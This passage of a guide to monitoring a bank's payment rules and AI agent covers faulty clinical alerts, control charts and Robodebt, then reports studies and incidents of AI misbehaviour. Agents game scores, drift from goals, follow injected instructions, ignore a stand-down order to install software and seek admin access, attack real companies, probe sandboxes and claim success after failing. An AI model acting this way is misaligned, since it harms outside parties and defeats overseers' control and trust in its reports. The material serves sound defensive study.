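A rule can also start causing trouble when its code and inputs haven't changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an example at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. The team reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which break into the user's work, for the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, which the team defined as alerts that staff neither accepted nor acknowledged.

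Eight of the eleven alerts fired at a steady rate. The firing rates of the other three had risen sharply. One of these three warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10% of overridden alerts. Technical staff checked its logic and found no errors or recent changes.

Interviews with clinical staff suggested a likely explanation, which was that around the time of the surge, the Mayo Clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and begun requiring masks only around high-risk patients. The alert also had an older design problem, because it was meant to help infection-control staff monitor patients but was later changed to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. At the site with most of the overrides, many nurses were new and thought the task wasn't part of their job.

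The study can't separate these causes. The masking policy changed across the whole organisation, so the change does not explain why most of the overrides came from one site. More likely, the new policy exposed a rule that was already interrupting the wrong people. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting them.

An engineer who checks only the rule's code will miss this kind of failure, so someone who knows the policy behind the rule has to review the rule when the policy changes. Changes in law should be easier to handle because a new law usually has a known starting date, but the bank must have recorded which rules implement which laws.

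### Inventory and tests

With an inventory of rules, a team can identify which rules a change elsewhere affects. For each rule, the inventory should list its purpose, owner, deputy, next review date, and every code, list and outside service it uses.

When a rule has no owner, staff forget that it exists. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016) describes an alert that reminded doctors to run blood tests on patients taking certain antipsychotic drugs. The alert used to fire 60 to 100 times a month, but this had fallen to between 10 and 20. When Kassakian asked the psychiatry department's contact about the alert, the contact had never heard of it and was trying to have a very similar one built. The Mayo team likewise concluded that every alert needs an owner in the clinical practice after it goes live.

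The deputy is needed because people take leave. The analyst who normally switched the Portland flu alert back on was away both times it stayed off. A review date in a shared system would have reminded somebody else to do it.

The list of dependencies matters because general announcements do not work well. The Portland hospital sent a notice when it retired the department that the height alert depended on, but its analysts received more than 200 such notices a month and had to work out which ones affected their rules. With a list of dependencies, software can send each notice only to the owners of affected rules. Wright and colleagues recommended such tools after the amiodarone case.

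The inventory should also save every version of a rule automatically. In Boston, analysts had to record their edits by hand in a separate database, which showed no change to the lead alert since 2006. The automatic log was also faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been. In Portland, each edit overwrote the previous version, which is one reason nine cases remained unexplained.

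Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The bank writes a set of test payments with known right answers and runs them through the rules after every change. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones, and having someone other than the rule's builder do the testing. In the lead case, testing the rule the analyst meant to edit would have found nothing wrong.

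The test has to follow the same path as a real case. An old test patient with amiodarone already on record would have kept code 40 and still triggered the alert, so only a newly entered prescription would have revealed the fault. The bank should likewise enter test payments through its current app rather than copy them from an old file. It also has to test the live system, because some rules work in the test environment but fail once they are moved to the live one. Some hospitals in the taxonomy study had a policy against live testing, which made such faults harder to find.

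Kassakian argues that a hospital probably cannot test its rules after every change elsewhere in the system, because there are too many changes. This is a strong objection to manual testing, but a weaker one for the payments desk, where software could run several hundred test payments every night if the bank can stop them from moving real money. However, tests only cover situations that somebody thought of, and nobody had written one for the nasal spray because it did not exist yet.

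### Charting how often a rule fires

A chart of how often a rule fires each day can reveal a change that nobody anticipated. Suppose the payments desk adds a rule that refers any payment from a device the customer has never used. The rule fires 40 times a day on average until a phone maker changes the identifiers its phones send. The rule then misses a quarter of the devices it should catch, and the average drops to 30.

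A standard control chart sets limits three standard deviations ("three sigma") either side of the normal average. If firings occur independently and at a steady average rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a normal mean of μ = 40, the limits are:

μ ± 3√μ = 40 ± 3√40 ≈ 21 and 59

The chart signals when the count is 21 or lower, or 59 or higher. After the drop to 30, each day has about a 5.4% chance of a count of 21 or lower, so the average wait for a signal is 1/0.054, or about 18 days. Most days look normal because the chart compares each day's count with the limits separately, without taking into account that the previous day's count was also low.

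A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. To detect a drop, the bank calculates this sum each day:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + μ − k − x)

Here x is the day's count and k is the allowance, a shortfall small enough to ignore. The allowance is usually half the size of the drop that the bank wants to catch, so k = 5 for a drop of 10. Each day then adds 35 − x to the sum, S, which never falls below zero. The chart signals when S exceeds a threshold, h, commonly set at about five standard deviations, which here gives h = 32.

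| Day | Firings (x) | 35 − x | Sum (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 29 | 6 | 19 |
| 5 | 26 | 9 | 28 |
| 6 | 33 | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | 28 | 7 | 37 |

In this invented week, no count comes close to the three-sigma limit of 21, but the CUSUM passes 32 on day seven. With an average of 30 firings a day, the sum rises by about 5 a day and typically takes six or seven days to signal.

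The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms in this example. If the bank had 200 rules like this one, all working normally, the lower three-sigma limit would produce about one false alarm a week in total, while the CUSUM would produce a few a year.

But this CUSUM works best for a drop of about 10 firings a day. If firings fell only to 36 a day, a drop smaller than the allowance, it would take roughly 100 days to signal. After a large drop, such as to 10 a day, the three-sigma chart would almost certainly signal on the first day and the CUSUM on the second. The two charts are easy to run together, and a second CUSUM that adds up x − μ − k can detect increases.

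Real counts are messier than Poisson counts. If payments surge on paydays, the daily standard deviation will be larger than √40, and the bank should estimate it from past data. If total volume varies a lot, the bank should chart the share of payments that trigger the rule instead of the count. With a normal share p and n payments that day, the limits are:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a rule fires 40 times in 10,000 payments, p is 0.4% and the limits are about 0.21% and 0.59%. On a Sunday with 5,000 payments, the limits widen to about 0.13% and 0.67%. Kassakian accepts plain counts if the number of opportunities to fire varies by no more than 20%.

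The bank should calculate the baseline from a period when somebody had checked that the rule worked, and reset it only after an intended change. Amiodarone alerts declined so gradually that each new low would have looked normal on a chart comparing each week with the previous few.

### How well charts find broken rules

Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts on their Portland data, using the three-sigma limit and tests for runs, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Only 154 of the 226 rules had a firing history steady enough for the method. The charts flagged 62 of these, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out by eye, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

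Those figures measure agreement with the expert, not success at finding broken rules. Only three of the 62 flagged rules were confirmed malfunctions, but the team did not investigate the 44 that the expert had passed over, so the true number could be higher. The charts missed a fourth malfunction, in the flu alert, because its firing was too seasonal, but the expert could see that two winters of alerts were missing.

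Many of the flagged rules may have changed for good reasons. An emergency-department alert about heart tracings without a matching order fired much less often after the hospital let nurses place those orders. Kassakian argues that more rules would be suitable for charting if analysts marked such changes on the charts as they happened. Analysts would also find it easier to explain a change from last week than one from five years ago.

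More complex statistical methods have had mixed results. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six anomaly-detection models on four alerts with known malfunctions.

| Model | How it looks for a change | Alerts in which it found the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson changepoint | Finds dates when the average count shifted | Lead screening, pneumococcal vaccination |
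| Bayesian changepoint | Estimates the probability of a shift at each date | Lead screening, pneumococcal vaccination |
| Hierarchical divisive changepoint | Repeatedly splits the series where the two sides differ most | Lead screening, pneumococcal vaccination |
| ARIMA | Predicts each count from earlier ones and flags large misses | Lead screening, pneumococcal vaccination |
| Seasonal hybrid ESD | Removes the seasonal pattern and flags outliers | Lead screening, pneumococcal vaccination |
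| E-Divisive with Median (EDM) | Splits the series using medians, which single spikes barely affect | Thyroid testing with amiodarone |

The fourth alert recommended aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease. The results suggest that a model that catches an abrupt stop may miss a slow decline, or vice versa. Four alerts are too few to show which model is best, and a test on known failures is easier than daily monitoring, where almost every rule is working. A bank could reasonably start with a three-sigma chart and a CUSUM, which its staff can check by hand, and then see which real failures they miss.

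### Override rates and comments

The override rate of a rule is the number of times people reject its output divided by the number of times they see it. A rise can mean that the rule fires at the wrong moment or for the wrong cases. At the Mayo Clinic, doctors and other staff overrode 99% of alerts about unverified medications. An expert panel explained that the alert fired when a doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

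A high override rate alone is weak evidence that a rule is out of date, because people dismiss correct alerts for many reasons. Even outside the eleven worst alerts, Mayo staff overrode about 75%. Reviewers can learn more by comparing each rule's override rate with its own past rate and breaking the results down by site and job. In the isolation case, that breakdown would have led the reviewer to the nurses at one hospital.

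Override comments can identify the fault directly. One hospital's alert recommended monitoring drug levels in patients taking cyclosporine, which is necessary when they swallow or inject it after a transplant but not when they use it as eye drops. A user overrode the alert with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital corrected the rule. In the taxonomy, reviews of override reasons uncovered five of the 68 malfunctions. Such reviews cannot uncover a rule that has stopped producing alerts altogether, because there are no overrides to review.

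At the payments desk, the analyst's overrides cover only a fraction of the rules' outputs, so the bank should also record the share of each rule's referred payments that the desk releases. If that share rises from 92% to 98%, the rule may be catching less fraud, or the agent may have become too lenient. Reviewing a sample of the released payments can help determine which.

### What a firing rate cannot show

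A chart shows that a rule has changed, so it helps little with a rule that was always wrong. In the taxonomy, 37 of the 68 malfunctions had been present since the rule went live. Analysts who start charting such a rule on its first day will take the faulty rate as normal. Close attention does not prevent these errors either. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions during a clinical trial of a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most came from design and build errors, and researchers traced them mainly by reading patient records and listening to doctors.

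Before launch, the bank can run a new rule on last month's payments and compare how many trigger it with an independent estimate. Somebody other than the builder should then read a sample of the payments that triggered the rule and a sample of those that did not. These checks would probably catch a mistyped age or amount, but they would not catch a mistake that the reader shares with the designer.

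A rule can also become less useful while its firing rate stays normal. If 16 more frauds of under £200 get through each day, the rule that allows small payments fires 9,466 times instead of its usual 9,450. That increase is well within the daily count's Poisson standard deviation of about 97, so no chart of the rule's firings would reveal it. The bank would have to examine a random sample of allowed payments or wait for outcome labels.

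Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a rule can do serious damage even when it works as its designers intended. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. If the two did not match, it issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*.

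The fault lay in income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income while she claims. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each, even when she was out of work. The rule would then treat correctly paid benefits as a debt. This error was most likely to affect people with irregular work, who are also among those most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

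The commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to the official inquiry's report (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The unlawful scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business), and the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

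A chart of debt notices would not have exposed any of this, because there was no period when the scheme had worked to compare them with. But other evidence was available early. According to the record of the inquiry's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases over the life of the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce all debts based on averaging to zero.

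Each tribunal decision was an outcome label for more than one person, because the same calculation produced everybody's debt. An organisation that corrects only the disputed case wastes that information. The payments desk should therefore link every successful complaint to the rule that produced the decision. If the complaint reveals a fault in the rule's logic, the owner should suspend the rule and look for everyone else it has affected, even if its firing rate has never changed.

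## How AI agents come to pursue something other than their task

A fixed rule does exactly what somebody wrote, even when it is out of date. An AI agent has more freedom, because it chooses which records to search and when it has seen enough to decide. The six frauds that the payments desk's agent releases on an ordinary day may be plain mistakes, in which it looked in the right places but misread what it found. Such mistakes are a different problem from an agent whose actions stop serving the task.

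An AI agent can come to pursue something other than its task in at least five ways. It may score well without achieving what the score was meant to measure (specification gaming), or move away from its goal over a long task (goal drift). It may follow instructions in something it reads, or do more than the bank delegated. Someone may also change its model, memory or instructions while the task stays the same.

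### Satisfying the score

Suppose the bank scores the agent by the share of its decisions that turn out to be right. On an ordinary day it correctly releases 434 genuine payments and correctly escalates 34 frauds, so it scores 468 out of 500, or 93.6%. An agent that released all 500 payments without opening any records would score 92%. If the bank also rewarded speed, that agent could get the higher score, although it would catch no fraud.

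Researchers often call this behaviour reward hacking, because it can start in training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a model can settle on an unintended solution that scores well, and developers have begun to encounter this as they use reinforcement learning for complex work such as programming.

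In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require several tools in sequence and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information found alongside the task. The desk's agent would take such a shortcut if it guessed the verdict from the reason for the referral without looking at the receiving account.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates that the security start-up Gray Swan published across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. One cheat in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times.

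The ranking is more useful than the rates. CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both tests show a wide gap between those two developers' models. But OpenAI and Anthropic models take the top seven places on Gray Swan's list, while on CheatBench Muse Spark 1.3, which is from neither company, came second to Opus 5.5, at 39%. The tests use different scenarios and may cover different versions, so a bank can't use either to estimate how often an agent would cheat on its payments.

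The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition, covering any shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked attempted to cheat on some cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter as well as its capability. A bank should not assume that a newer or stronger model will fix the problem. The bank could test candidate models on payments where the referral reason and the receiving account suggest opposite verdicts.

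### Drifting over a long stretch of work

If the bank runs the agent in one long session, by late afternoon its context holds several hundred finished cases, about 88% of them releases. The agent has drifted if that history makes it release a payment it would have escalated in the morning on the same evidence. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to detect and correct in real time because it builds gradually from actions that each look plausible.

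The best-known experiment uses a simulated investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made a language model the fund's manager and gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never instructed it to change. The team measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed run of the same agent:

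drift = φ(undisturbed) − φ(test)

Here φ is the share of available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and an increase in the share counts as zero.

The team tested four models from 2024 with 20 random seeds. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents supposed to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents supposed to reduce emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

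Clear wording was not enough to prevent drift in a harder version of the test, where the agent had to pursue profit temporarily to serve its real goal and then recognise when to switch back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. All the agents were worse at selling old holdings than at choosing new ones. An agent on the payments desk might similarly apply a new instruction to new referrals but leave the cases it had already queued unchanged.

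To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a word or part of a word). Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless text, and drift increased with the number of meaningless responses. The agents therefore seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than forgetting an instruction given much earlier. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence only suggestive.

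Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, also gives reason to doubt that length alone causes these failures. Its runs exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with how full the context was.

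Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of these newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models did less well when they had to switch goals partway through.

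Menon and colleagues also checked whether a short test of obedience could predict drift. They gave each model one goal in its standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, then recorded which it followed. The results predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B usually followed its standing instructions but drifted in several other tests, and the Gemini models did roughly the reverse. To learn how its agent behaves after 400 cases, a bank therefore has to test it over a run of that length.

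The bank could avoid most of this by starting a fresh session for every payment. The agent would then lose useful information, such as that three other customers had tried to pay the same account that morning. The bank could keep this information in a database, where the agent could look up earlier payments without seeing a long record of its own decisions.

### Taking direction from what it reads

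The agent reads text from outsiders, including payment references, invoices and emails. A fraudster might write on an invoice that the bank has already verified the builder's new account. The agent should treat this as a claim to check. If the agent treats the claim as permission to release the payment, it is in effect following the fraudster's instructions.

An attacker can redirect an agent by planting malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to read, which NIST calls agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Resistance varies widely between models. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica.

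An agent can also go wrong after reading something harmless. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents for its daily work. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a software tool immediately. An oversight agent objected. The head of the lab agreed to wait, and the oversight agent told the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the message.

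Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread was for human developers, and nobody asked the agent to install anything. When he asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found in the lab's systems. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

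Over the next several minutes, the agent installed 107 components and overwrote the register of its existing skills, which removed all 17 from the list. Each time a step failed, it tried something that needed more access, ending with an administrator command that the system blocked. The head of the lab noticed and stopped the agent about 12 minutes after the conversation began. The oversight agent found and removed one unauthorised package the next day, but only a detailed review days later found the 107 components and the damaged register.

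The thread may not have caused any of this. The agent already favoured the tool, its instructions were both to ask first when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking", and nothing in the software enforced the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences using a single case. Cuadros also built and operated the system, although the account of what happened relies mainly on its logs. The logs from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access contain nothing comparable, which suggests that loose permissions alone do not explain why it happened that day.

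In 2025 Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its office, to run at a profit. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away some of the stock. They were entitled to ask, but they had no authority over the shop's prices. Arike and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in the agent in their simulated fund. Emails that appealed to its helpfulness, for instance towards pension funds, worked better than emails that bluntly demanded a change. A customer who pleads for an urgent release may therefore have more influence on the payments agent than one who demands it.

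### Doing more than the bank delegated

The agent might go beyond its task, which Wang and colleagues call boundary violation. For example, if it finds that four unrelated people have paid into a nine-day-old account, it might write to warn them. The bank might welcome the warning, but it asked the agent only to assess one payment. If the account belongs to a new charity, the agent will have wrongly told four donors that they are victims of fraud.

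In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find secret information on a practice system, and the instructions did not specify which systems it could touch. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information where it was supposed to look, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs.

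Anthropic replayed parts of the record with small changes to find out what would have stopped the model.

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was long established | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

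The model had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It had assumed it had permission. When Anthropic paused the record and asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted. The payments agent could make the same kind of assumption if the bank gave it a tool that could both search and freeze accounts without saying when to use it.

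Agents can also exceed their limits because they have no permitted way to finish a task. Anthropic built simulated software and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Claude Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions or take excessive access. The newest models exceeded their limits less often in these results, but both sets of results come from the companies that sell the models.

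### When the model, memory or instructions change

The agent can change while the desk's task stays the same. The supplier may replace the model, software may shorten the agent's memory to save space, or the manager may add a line to the agent's instructions. Even a request for shorter answers can make the work worse, as the Claude Code episode showed.

A model that takes over from one that has drifted from its goal can continue the drift. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the simulated fund until it had drifted, then handed the work and its full history to a newer model for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch, generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder test where the history included a switch of goals after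 32 steps.

This inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents ordered a queue of patients and most newer models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suspect that this was because the task was simpler. The payments agent also makes a simple choice, between release and escalation, but it must first decide what to search, which is less simple. The bank should therefore start the new model with a clean history when it changes models, which takes little effort.

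An agent may keep pursuing its old goal after its instructions change. In another test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. A manager who edits the payments agent's instructions therefore can't assume that its later decisions will follow them.

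Memory is the least visible of the three. When an agent's context grows too long, software often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *The Horizon Gap* identifies compaction as one way agents can drift, because the summary can silently omit material. If the payments agent's summary left out the instruction to check the age of every receiving account, the loss would not show up in the supplier's version number or the bank's written instructions.

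### Keeping to a false premise

An agent's instructions can also contain a factual error. Suppose they say that another team has already verified every account held at the bank itself. This was true when the manager wrote it, but the team stopped verifying them in June. A fixed rule built on that assumption would fail for the same reason. Unlike the rule, the agent can see evidence that the assumption is false, such as the four unrelated payments, but it may not use that evidence.

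Anthropic's test incidents are the best-documented example. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying. The model uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's live database. Throughout, its written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as simulated.

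The model could recognise the evidence as real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

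Changing the model's beliefs did not necessarily change its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It abandoned its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

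Reminders became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. This fits the pattern-copying that Arike and colleagues suspected, because a few of the model's own recent actions were enough to outweigh the instruction. A correction at the top of the payments agent's instructions may therefore have little effect by the fiftieth case.

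These replays have limits. They start from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a fresh simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use should be far lower. Whenever the two newer models acted harmfully, they had already concluded that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right.

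### Changed goal, unclear instruction or lack of skill?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that models that cheat on its tasks understand what users want, because they disavow cheating when asked. It concludes that these models seem misaligned with users' goals. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, and says some models may have misunderstood the rules. Cuadros and Maiga think their agent gave more weight to a general instruction to be resourceful than to a specific order to stand down, but they cannot rule out that it is generally poor at following conflicting instructions.

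In July 2026, Anthropic said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because their instructions called it a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still finds no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise.

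Some of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. METR compares a model's behaviour with what the user wants, while Anthropic compares it with the task the model received. A model that cheats to pass a test can pursue the task exactly as set while working against the person who set it.

The rest can be tested by experiment. For example, if the bank discovers that the payments agent has been releasing payments without checking the receiving account, the bank can replay those cases, changing one thing at a time.

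| Explanation | What the bank changes | Result that supports it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | It states that the agent must check the account before any release | The agent checks, and still does so many cases later | Correct the instructions |
| Lack of skill | It gives the same clear instruction with one short, simple case | The agent attempts the check and gets it wrong | Use a better model, or let ordinary software make the check |
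| Different goal | It keeps the instruction and the case but rewards faster decisions | The agent checks when speed earns nothing and skips the check when it does | Change the reward, and retrain or replace the model |

By this standard, Opus 4.7's attack on the real company looks largely like a case of unclear instructions, because an explicit prohibition stopped it completely. Lack of skill better explains some failures that resemble drift. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each test condition. The task gave them no reason to pursue a different goal. They lost track of verified progress or stopped too early, which a bank could address by having ordinary software count the items.

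The cause of Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to identify. It could recognise real systems, and clear reminders stopped working within a few turns, so neither ignorance nor unclear wording is a sufficient explanation. But it also kept working on the exercise it had been given, which would be unexpected if it had a new goal of its own. Most likely, it gave too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the limits on it. Rewording the instructions would not fix that. Anthropic found less biased reasoning after it added more alignment exercises to a model's training.

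Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop can also help. In another incident, an internal research model looked for new targets after its assigned one shut down. Anthropic replayed the record with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The agent on the payments desk can stop by escalating, and a manager who tells it to escalate less often makes that harder.

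Asking the agent for its reasons is not a reliable test. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Cincinnati agent first reported its installation as a technical failure caused by a missing component, and described a breach of policy only later, in a structured interview. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic told it that the operators would not read the answer.

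The bank can limit the damage before it knows the cause. In Cincinnati, the agent acknowledged an order to stand down, then installed the software anyway. Its final command was blocked because its account lacked administrator rights. That restriction would have blocked the command whether the agent had a different goal, had misread "continué" or was bad at following instructions.

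## What has to be monitored in an AI agent

Permissions stopped only the Cincinnati agent's last command, and the laboratory took days to discover what else the agent had done. To notice such behaviour sooner, an organisation has to decide what to observe. The payments desk can start with what happens to customers' money, then check the agent's actions, their order and the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. It can also test the agent on payments for which the desk already knows the correct decision.

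| What the bank observes | What this catches | What this misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in the world | Work the agent reported but did not do; losses | Careless decisions that turn out well | Low for checking records; outcome labels take weeks |
| Actions and permissions | Forbidden or unusual actions | Harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take | Low, because ordinary software can do it |
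| The whole sequence of steps | Skipped checks, loops, work unrelated to the task | Many side effects; anything the log leaves out | Roughly one more model run per case |
| Written reasoning | Stated plans and false assumptions | Influences the agent does not write down | More text to review; the supplier may not provide it |
| Repeated test tasks | Changes after an update; inconsistent decisions | Situations nobody put in the test | Several runs per task after every change |

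### Results in the world

Outcome labels arrive too late to stop a bad release, but the bank's software can check within seconds whether the agent did what it reported. If the agent reports that it has escalated a payment, the bank's records should show the payment on hold and the file in the analyst's queue.

Agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 3% of their failures on telecoms tasks, but in 45% to 48% of their failures on tasks where only the agent could change the records. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a model that submitted its work as finished in every trial, although an outside test accepted only 44% of it. The problem persists in newer models. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,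 OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

An agent can also get a good result despite doing bad work, for example by releasing a genuine payment without opening a record. The bank therefore has to check what the agent did as well as how the case turned out.

### Hard limits on actions

A hard limit is a restriction that software outside the model enforces. When the agent asks to release a payment, the software checks the payment, its amount and the agent's permissions. It then carries out the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve. It logs every request. The bank might let the agent release only payments in its own queue, and only up to £5,000.

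An instruction not to exceed £5,000 is much weaker because, as Jarmak points out, a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its capabilities. In the database incident she discusses, the same failure could affect both the original data and the recovery data, so the backup offered no separate protection.

The log of refused requests is useful even when no forbidden action goes through. If the software normally refuses two requests a day and one morning refuses 30, the agent, its instructions or the payments have changed.

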